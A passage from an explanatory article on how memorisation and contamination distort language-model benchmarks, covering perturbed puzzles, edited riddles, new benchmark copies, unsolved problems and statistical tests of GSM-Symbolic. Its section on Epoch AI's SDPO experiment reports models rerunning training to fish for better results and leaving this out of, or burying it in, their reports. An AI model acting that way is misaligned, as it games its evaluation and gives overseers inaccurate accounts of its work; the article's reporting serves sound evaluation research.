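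The score needs a baseline because it also counts ordinary slips. A model that has memorised nothing and gets any puzzle right 80% of the time would solve about 80 puzzles out of 100. After a change it would solve about 64 of those again, and the 16 it missed would give it a score of 0.16. The score can also be low because a model solves hardly anything. Xie and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy, and compared the puzzles used in training with new ones of the same kind.

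The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles at a time, each with two to eight people. GPT-4o mini reached close to 100% accuracy on the easier training puzzles. Memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. These scores were higher on training puzzles than on new ones, and higher when a statement changed than when only the wording did.

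The most severe test reversed the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The logic was no harder, because the correct answer is the old one with the labels exchanged. The trained models still got almost none of these puzzles right, and Llama 3 8B's memorisation score was about 0.8. The models seem to have kept the usual meaning of "knight".

Yet the same training made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer people, even when the training data contained questions and answers without reasoning steps. As training went on, Llama 3 8B memorised more puzzles, but it also became less likely to fail a changed version of a puzzle it had solved.

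A model's memorisation score can rise even as the model gets better at solving changed puzzles, because the score also depends on accuracy on the training puzzles. Suppose a model first solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 75% of those after a change, for a score of 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. Later it solves all of them and fails 50% after a change, for a score of 0.50, but it now solves 50 changed puzzles out of 100 instead of 10. A high memorisation score therefore shows that part of a result depends on familiarity, but it is weak evidence of whether the model has also learned to reason. To judge that, a tester has to look at accuracy on the changed puzzles.

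### "None of the other answers"

A simple way to keep a model from answering a multiple-choice question by recall is to remove the right answer. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues did this with questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical knowledge. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, they replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then confirmed that this was the only correct choice in 68 of them.

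PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the study's six models as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got 6 of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. These counts may be increases in errors over the original questions, not total errors, but the models differed widely either way. *None of the Others* (2025) proposes the same replacement for multiple-choice benchmarks in general.

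An important objection is that the replacement makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart. Someone who is fairly unsure can still choose Canberra as the most likely. If "None of the other answers" replaces Canberra, the same person has to be confident that Sydney is wrong.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) gives evidence that language models compare options in this way. Models that had answered a question wrongly had to mark every option that seemed correct. When they marked more than one, the right option was among them in about 79% to 94% of cases, so they had recognised it but preferred another. Removing the right option from such a model's list leaves only wrong options that it finds plausible.

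Whether this counts as a side demand depends on what the test is for. Choosing the best of four options is an exam skill, but doctors have to reject diagnoses that are plausible and wrong. The drop is therefore relevant to clinical use even if memorisation did not cause it.

Two controls would help explain the drop in scores. A tester could replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers" to see whether the model avoids the phrase or chooses it too often. The tester could also replace the correct option with the phrase in questions the model is unlikely to have seen. If scores fall just as far on those questions, the drop is weak evidence that the model memorised answers.

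Withholding all the options avoids the phrase. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares medical questions that a model can reconstruct from memory with those it can't. Models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct when given options, and 14.5 points higher without them. Familiar questions may also be easier, but the options seem to hide part of familiarity's advantage. Familiarity didn't explain why larger models did better, since the questions that only the larger of two related models got right tended to be ones it was less able to reconstruct.

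### Famous riddles without the trick

A riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the departure day to Monday, so the question no longer needs a trick answer. They edited 30 well-known riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models and 100 people. Each model tried every item ten times. The table shows six of the models, and the last column gives the share of original riddles that each model completed almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

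| Solver | Original riddles | Trick removed | Completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the edited riddles. The better a model could recall a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the edited version. This is roughly what we would expect from the Einstellung effect. Unlike the hard variants in MATH-Perturb, the edited riddles are mostly easier than the originals, so difficulty can't explain the drop.

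But memorizing the riddles did not always lead a model to make the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same number of riddles from memory, yet their scores on the edited versions differed by 51 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had evidently memorized many of the old solutions but usually did not give them when they no longer applied.

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people adapt their reasoning more flexibly than the models do. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the study left out answers from people who already knew the riddle. A person who has never heard the riddle about the horse called Friday has no familiar solution to overcome. People who know all 30 originals would be a better comparison, and they might fall for the edited versions more often.

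Some of the edited riddles also encourage readers to look for a trick. In one, the reader is told that a boat full of people has more than one person on board and must explain how that is possible. In ordinary conversation, nobody asks this unless something is odd. The people in the study read the same wording and mostly answered literally, so the wording can explain only part of the models' errors.

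The most serious limitation is that the models had little room to reason. None ran in a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for an answer and one sentence of explanation. The grandmasters in the chess study also saw the familiar solution first, but they found the better one seconds later. A model that must answer at once has little chance to do the same. The scores therefore show which solution early-2026 models produce first, and probably understate how often they would correct themselves given more room to reason.

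Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark from November, ran a related test on 18 models, including the strongest of late 2026. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt, but they solved an average of 85.8% of the families when they had to get every variant right on repeated attempts. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model, with 92.4%.

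Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbols than on images. This suggests that current models seldom fail short written questions when they can reason at length. But Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions instead of editing famous ones. A model could do well on these and still give the original answer to an edited riddle, because a new question has no well-known solution for the model to repeat.

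## Using problems that had no published answer

When a test problem is a variant, a model that knows the original may benefit from it in ways that are hard to trace. Testers can avoid this by using problems whose answers had not appeared in any text when the model's training ended. These can be new problems written in the style of an old benchmark, problems that appeared after the training data ended, or unsolved research problems. All three kinds can leak, and even those that don't may be familiar in other ways.

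### New copies of an old benchmark

The best-known example of a rewritten benchmark is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. To check whether the new problems resembled the originals, they showed people sets of five problems, one of them new. People picked out the new one about 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

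Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests that those models had partly memorised it.

The close match between the two sets makes the comparison fair, but it also lets a model with a stored method solve both. A drop on GSM1k is therefore good evidence of contamination, but finding no drop is only weak evidence of competence.

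Problems also stop being new once someone publishes them, so Zhang and colleagues kept most of theirs private. But anyone who tests a commercial model still has to send the questions to the company's servers.

### Problems dated after training

Evaluators can use new contest questions and newly published experiments without writing problems of their own, but a model may have had access to the answers despite the recent dates. Companies often continue to train a model on newer text after the main training data ends. A result may circulate as a draft long before its official date, and a new contest question may repeat an old one. A model that can search the web may also find the answer there.

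Old and new items can also differ in difficulty, as *AssayBench* (2026) shows. This biology benchmark, by De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech, consists of CRISPR screens. These experiments alter thousands of genes and record which changes affect a cell, for example by making leukaemia cells more vulnerable to a drug. The model reads a description of the experiment and ranks 100 genes by predicted effect, strongest first. A score of 0 is no better than a random list, and 1 is perfect.

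The main test set has 334 entries from after 2021. The researchers added 19 screens published from September 2025 onwards, which the models were unlikely to have seen.

| Method | Main test set | 19 newest screens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.157 | 0.111 | −29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 | 0.098 | −33% |
| Counting frequent genes | 0.133 | 0.089 | −33% |

The newest screens are probably harder, because the score of the counting method in the last row fell just as far as those of the two language models. That method ranks genes by how often they mattered in similar screens published before 2021, and it could not have memorised either set. The drop for the language models is therefore not clear evidence of memorisation. The newest screens are also of a different kind, as 17 of the 19 measure molecular activity inside the cell, compared with about 12% of the main set.

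The results differed on a second measure, the share of listed genes that had an effect, adjusted for how many there were to find. On the newest screens, scores rose slightly for both language models (from 22% to 23% for Gemini 3 Pro) and fell for the counting method. With only 19 screens from five publications, none of these changes can be estimated precisely.

### Separating date from fame

Older experiments have had more time to become famous. A model may do better on them because many later papers discuss their results, in which case the publication date matters only because it correlates with fame.

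Suppose a model scores 0.18 on every famous screen and 0.10 on every obscure one, whatever their age. If 75 of 100 older screens are famous but only 25 of 100 newer ones are, the model averages 0.16 on the older screens and 0.12 on the newer ones. The difference disappears when a tester compares older and newer screens that are equally famous.

De Brouwer and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a regression, which estimated the effect of each factor, including publication year, citation count and type of screen, while holding the others constant. Citation count largely explained the apparent effect of publication year on Gemini 3 Pro's scores. This suggests that citation counts would indicate familiarity better than dates, at least for scientific results.

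Citations may also reflect how easy a screen is to predict, not only exposure to it. Researchers may cite a screen more often because its results were clear or involved well-studied genes, and both would make it easier to predict even for someone who had never read the paper. Running the same regression on the counting method would help test this. If its scores also rise with citations, part of the effect comes from easier screens.

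### Unpublished and unsolved problems in mathematics

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath uses problems that mathematicians wrote for it and kept unpublished. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

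The answers to these problems were not public, but they did exist. In January 2025, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but no one can confirm that from a score alone.

Research problems avoid this difficulty because they have no solution to leak, as long as they really are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, did not know about.

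A year later, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. A few of the results could be forgotten solutions from earlier work, but it is very unlikely that most are.

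In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had overlooked an earlier proof. The new one was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### What a new proof rules out

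These results show that recalling answers can't explain everything the strongest models can do. A single stored recipe is also very unlikely to explain the Riemann hypothesis result, since mathematicians knew the published methods and had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years.

The proof may still combine known techniques in a new way, as human proofs usually do. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, but it doesn't check where the ideas came from. To find out how far a model can go beyond familiar methods, a tester would have to compare the proof with earlier work step by step.

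Human guidance is another possible source of the ideas. Alpöge guided the approach, though by his account "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Guidance is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's manuscripts, because the model worked mostly from single prompts. The individual results in them are less remarkable than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they are better evidence of what a model can do without a mathematician's guidance.

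Neither result shows how reliably a model handles ordinary variants. Someone who can prove a hard theorem may still misread an edited riddle, and the best models of early 2026 often misread such riddles when they had to answer quickly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored surprisingly badly on a set of puzzle games, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks.

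### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI that gave less impressive results. The experiment tested whether a model could invent a method as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published but the model had never seen. SDPO improves a language model by having it learn from its own mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to find a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after correcting for how much its technique slowed training and excluding gains that broke the terms of the task. Even that 15% seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5 made no real progress.

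Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better-looking result through random variation. Claude Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them at all in its own. A tester who relied on these reports would have overestimated what the models had achieved.

By the time Epoch AI finished the study, developers had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO. It never named the method in its report, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

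GPT-6 Astra is also a stronger model, so its lead over the older two does not measure how much knowing the answer helps. A cleaner comparison would give one model the task with and without the paper. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the paper's text, and the model still fell short of the original result. Carrying out a known idea was therefore difficult too, so a lack of new ideas can't explain all the failures.

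One task is a small sample, but another study had a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests in this area use tasks whose success is easy to verify, while success in real research is often hard to verify. Verification is easier in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof.

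These findings may soon be out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported fast progress on abilities that matter for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on games they have never seen. Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The model has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, with no words, numbers or recognisable objects to help it. The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both with at least 50% less code than two separate programs.

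For each level it completes, a model earns (human moves ÷ model's moves)², with a small bonus for using fewer moves than the human. A model that needs twice as many moves earns 25%. The test stops a model after five times the human's number of moves, so a model that finished every level just in time would score about 4%. The best score at release in March 2026 was 0.50%, so models finished very few levels.

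The table shows how quickly this changed. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. In the other set-up, it also keeps its private reasoning.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
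| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). According to the same report, keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off raised this model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% in OpenAI's own comparison.

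If the aim is to measure how well a model learns a new game, making it work from short notes also tests a separate skill, because human players remember what they were thinking. Relying on notes also made reasoning effort matter more. With notes alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, compared with about 98% at both when its reasoning was kept. The standard set-up is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions.

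### How unseen games can still become familiar

The two earlier ARC benchmarks, which use static grid puzzles, also had hidden test items. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models became familiar with them anyway, because the hidden puzzles were too similar to the public ones. A company could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions and train on the correct ones. In one test, Gemini 3 called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC puzzles usually show those numbers in those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

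ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made its hidden games unlike the 25 public ones. An early trial suggests that narrow preparation helps little with such games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with specially written support software and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the software.

This does not rule out broader preparation. Companies may have trained newer models on many invented games of the same general type, and the 55 hidden games in the main ranking pass through the companies' servers during testing. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to discount scores that come from targeting the benchmark, but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data.

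A separate competition is a useful check because it uses another 55 hidden games and the systems run offline. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open model and scored 75.56% on the competition's public ranking. The entry tested guesses about each game's rules and saved what it learned in files, with no training on the test games. These systems are very unlikely to have recalled solutions to the hidden games. But their designers built them for this kind of game, so the scores are weaker evidence of how they would handle a different kind of unfamiliar task.

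### Selected successes and average scores

OpenAI's manuscripts show that a model can sometimes solve a problem nobody had solved, whereas GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score measures the share of a fixed set of problems that the model solved, so its failures count too.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of proving a certain theorem in one attempt. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A proof checker can discard the failures, so a mathematician ends up with a correct proof if any attempt succeeds. Someone who asks once and can't check the answer gets a wrong one 98% of the time.

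Selecting successes can also make luck look like skill. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and a list of only those 25 is no evidence of ability. But nobody arrives at a long proof by guessing, so one verified proof shows that the system, including any human help, could produce it. It doesn't show how often the system would succeed again.

To estimate that, a reader needs to know how many problems the model tried and how they were chosen. OpenAI's 372 results are about 9% of the 4,000 problems, and some are only partial progress. This percentage can't be judged against the 97.6% on FrontierMath, because mathematicians had already solved every FrontierMath problem, while the 4,000 problems had no known solutions. Adding harder problems to the list would lower the percentage without any change in the model.

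In Epoch AI's test, models had to match the performance of SDPO, a training method, within a fixed budget. Its developers published SDPO because it worked, while many other ideas for training methods presumably failed and remained unpublished. Human researchers might often fail under the same conditions as the models, so giving the task to several human teams would show how much of the gap between the models and SDPO reflects a difference in ability.

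## Deciding whether a drop in score is real

If a model scores 90% on familiar problems and 85% on changed ones, the gap may come from familiarity, but chance or slightly harder problems could also produce it. Changed-number problems keep the story and steps of a school problem but replace its numbers. They are a good case for learning to tell these causes apart because several teams have analysed the same benchmark and disagreed about it.

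### New numbers in 100 school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates. In one original problem, a boy has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the solver must work out how many bouncy balls are in a new tube that brings his total to 62 toys (the answer is 14). The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and gives a range for each. The team filled in every template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models.

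They also made a version with an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
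| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models are not capable of "genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data. The two changes support that idea to very different degrees. GPT-4o's score barely fell when the researchers changed the names and numbers, but it fell 32 points when they added an irrelevant clause to the problem.

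### How far a score moves by chance

A model that gets 90 of 100 problems right would probably not get exactly 90 of another 100 like them. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this variation:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points

The model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Near a score of 50% the standard error is larger, about 5 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that scores varied more on harder versions of the problems and took this as a sign that the models found pattern-matching harder. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the variation grows whenever a score falls from 90% towards 50%, whatever the reason for the drop.

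When every original has a matching variant, a tester can compare them problem by problem. Suppose a model gives these results:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 81 | 9 |
| **Original wrong** | 4 | 6 |

The score falls from 90% to 85%. A *paired test* leaves out the 87 problems with the same result on both versions and uses only the other 13, which are 9 losses and 4 gains. If the change made no difference, each of those 13 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The *p-value* is the chance of then getting a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4, in either direction, and here it is about .27. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below .05, so this drop could easily be luck.

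With 1,000 problems and the same rates, the model would lose 90 and gain 40. The drop would still be 5 points, but p would be below .0001. That would be strong evidence that the model's accuracy differs between the two versions, but it would not show why.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a drop of a given size. If a model really loses 9% of problems and gains 4%, a paired test on 100 problems has about a one in five chance of reaching significance. A tester would need a little over 400 problems for a four in five chance. The small chess studies that missed the experts' advantage on random boards also had low power.

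### Why 50 variants are not 50 problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues had 5,000 variants, which sounds like plenty, but they had only 100 originals to compare them with.

Suppose a model always solves 70 of the templates and solves each of the other 30 with a probability of 60%, whatever numbers are filled in. Its expected score is 88%. On any one set of 100 problems, the score has a standard error of √(30 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 2.7 points. Averaging over 50 sets of variants reduces that to 0.4 points. But there is only one set of originals, so the standard error of the original score stays at 2.7 points however many variants the tester adds. Drops smaller than about 5 points would be hard to distinguish from luck.

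The significance test in the GSM-Symbolic paper treated the score on the original questions as exact and checked whether the average score on the 50 variant sets differed from it. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the 50 sets. The original set is as subject to luck as any of the others, so its score also has an error of about 3.4 points. With that error included, the drop of 5.9 points is only 1.7 standard errors, and p is about .09. The paper's test counted only the standard error of the 50-set average, about 0.5 points, which makes the same drop around twelve standard errors.

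Mirzadeh and colleagues have since accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses, and someone who doesn't should always fail it, so even random-looking variation is a sign of weak reasoning. This consistency is reasonable to want, although people who understand school arithmetic also make occasional slips. But inconsistency is different from a drop in score. If changing the names makes a model fail ten problems it had solved and solve ten it had failed, the model is inconsistent, but its average score is unchanged.

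A *mixed model* is a standard way to analyse groups of related items. For each language model, it estimates

log odds of a right answer = average level + template's own level + *b* × variant

where "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a changed version. Each template gets its own level of difficulty, so 50 right answers to one easy template do not count as 50 separate successes. The number *b* measures the effect of the change. Researchers usually convert it to an *odds ratio*, and a ratio of 1 means no effect. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds of a right answer, for example from 9 to 1 (90%) to 4.5 to 1 (82%).

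### A rerun with 20 open models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, fitted this kind of mixed model after rerunning 20 of the original open-weight models. They estimated the uncertainty by repeating the analysis on 2,000 random samples of templates, keeping each original together with its variants.

Scores changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, all for the worse. Twenty tests at the .05 level will produce one false alarm on average even if nothing has changed, so the team also applied a correction for the number of tests. After that correction, only Phi-2's drop from 60% to 40% was still significant.

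The earlier ICLR Blogposts analysis, which used only the published totals, found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Two of those four results probably come from copying errors in the GSM-Symbolic paper. For both Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, the paper's table gives the base version exactly the same average and spread on the variants as the instruction-tuned version. In the rerun, the base Gemma 7B's score hardly changed (48% to 47.7%) instead of falling 24 points, and the base Llama 3 8B lost 8 points instead of gaining 14.

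Długosz and colleagues argue that the original conclusion about reasoning rests on "shaky statistical ground". They are right that the evidence for most individual models is weak. But a test with 100 originals often misses a real drop, so a nonsignificant result is poor evidence that nothing changed. Llama 3 8B Instruct's loss of 7.1 points was not significant (p = .078), while Gemma 2B's loss of 7.0 points was (p = .030). All the significant drops were 6.9 points or larger, and none of the other models lost more than 7.1. The count of eight therefore mostly reflects how large a drop had to be for this test to detect it.

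Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, at least 19 would fall about once in 50,000 tries. But the results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those were a little easier than their variants, nearly all the models would do worse on the variants, and testing another model would add very little evidence. Many of the models are also closely related, such as the basic and instruction-trained versions of one system.

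Ivanova and colleagues tried to reduce the second problem by choosing one model from each of seven families. The overall drop was just significant with the largest model from each family (p = .047), but not with the smallest (p = .078). Choosing models this way doesn't help with the shared questions, which would require new originals. Small open models of that period most likely did lose a few points on these variants. The next question is whether the variants were harder.

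### Larger numbers in the variants

The template for the toy problem allows 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it cannot produce the original problem, whose answer was 14. In one variant, the boy has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and the total is 238. Mistral 7B Instruct added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total from that sum, got −80 and replied that the problem contained an error. The first mistake is an arithmetic slip, while the second is closer to a failure of reasoning.

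Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much such slips lower accuracy on this template. With the published ranges, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right about 82% of the time, versus 87% with ranges closer to the original numbers. That difference is nearly as large as the model's overall drop. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was less than one point. These estimates cover only one template, so they show that number size can affect scores, but not how much it did overall.

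Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this objection. They reported that the range of numbers had not grown much and that modern models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. In Gemma 2 9B's answers, 98.9% of the calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But if a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 95.7% to 93.4%, so arithmetic slips alone could lower the score by around two points.

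Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of problems and found a clear shift towards larger numbers in the variants. They then scored each problem for number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, which roughly counts the digits. The original toy problem scores 5.1 and the variant with 238 toys scores 7.4. Adding this score to the mixed model shows whether variants are still harder than originals with numbers of similar size.

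Four of the eight significant drops stopped being significant after this adjustment. It would be a mistake to conclude that number size explained all four, as the odds ratios show:

| Model | Odds ratio before | After adjusting for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
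| Mathstral 7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

For Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral 7B Instruct, the estimated effect shrank a lot, so larger numbers probably caused a good part of the drop. Gemma 2B's estimate hardly moved. It lost significance mainly because it had been close to the threshold, so a small change raised p from .030 to .081. Comparing the estimates is more informative than checking which ones pass a threshold.

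A tester can avoid most of this trouble by choosing the ranges so that the original questions are typical of what each template produces. A tester can also change only the names. When Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried this, the scores stayed much closer to those on the original questions.

### The same models with other prompts

Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight models four new prompts. All the prompts began with eight worked examples, but the solutions were written differently. One set used new wording, another listed the given quantities and the goal before solving, and two had the model write a short program that a computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the new prompts.

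| Prompt | Average change for the eight models | Significant drops |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −9.2 points | 8 |
| New wording | −4.0 points | 2 |
| Quantities and goal listed first | −3.2 points | 1 |
| Short program | +0.4 points | 1 |
| Program with quantities and goal listed | −1.3 points | 0 |

Some of this shrinkage would have happened anyway. The team retested these eight models because their drops had been large, and a large drop is usually partly bad luck, which tends not to repeat. The team did not try the new prompts on the other 12 models, some of which might have shown a significant drop for the first time. Some sizeable changes also counted as not significant, such as the 5.8 points Mistral 7B Instruct lost when it had to list the quantities first.

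The two kinds of new prompt are easier to compare with each other, because the same selection affects both. The models still lost 3 or 4 points on average when they did their own arithmetic, but almost nothing when a computer did it. This is consistent with arithmetic slips causing part of the drop, though eight models answering the same questions are too few to settle it.

### A large drop with a disputed cause

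All 25 models, by contrast, did significantly worse with the irrelevant clause, according to the ICLR Blogposts analysis, and some lost more than 60 points. Chance cannot explain that, so the dispute is about what the drop means.

A solver might reasonably think that a number in a school problem is there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March test of this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Scores fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117 of the problems. On those, the three models lost 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was significant.

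In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's three-point baskets later turned out to be worth two points, which could change his total. One clause that passed described a discount for purchases larger than the one in the problem.

Progress since 2024 can't explain the difference, because the test included the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper appeared. The results are good evidence that ambiguous clauses can produce a huge drop, but weaker evidence about the original clauses, which may have been better or worse than the new ones. The audit may also have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore. When a second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, the drops were still not significant. With only 117 problems, the test could miss a real loss of a few points.

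Some of the errors in the original study were clearly the model's fault. In one problem, Liam has to pay today's prices for school supplies, and an added clause mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Neither study gave the problems to people to find out how many of the added clauses mislead a careful reader. Nobody seems to have rerun either version of the benchmark on the strongest models of late 2026.

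### A drop measured from the wrong starting point

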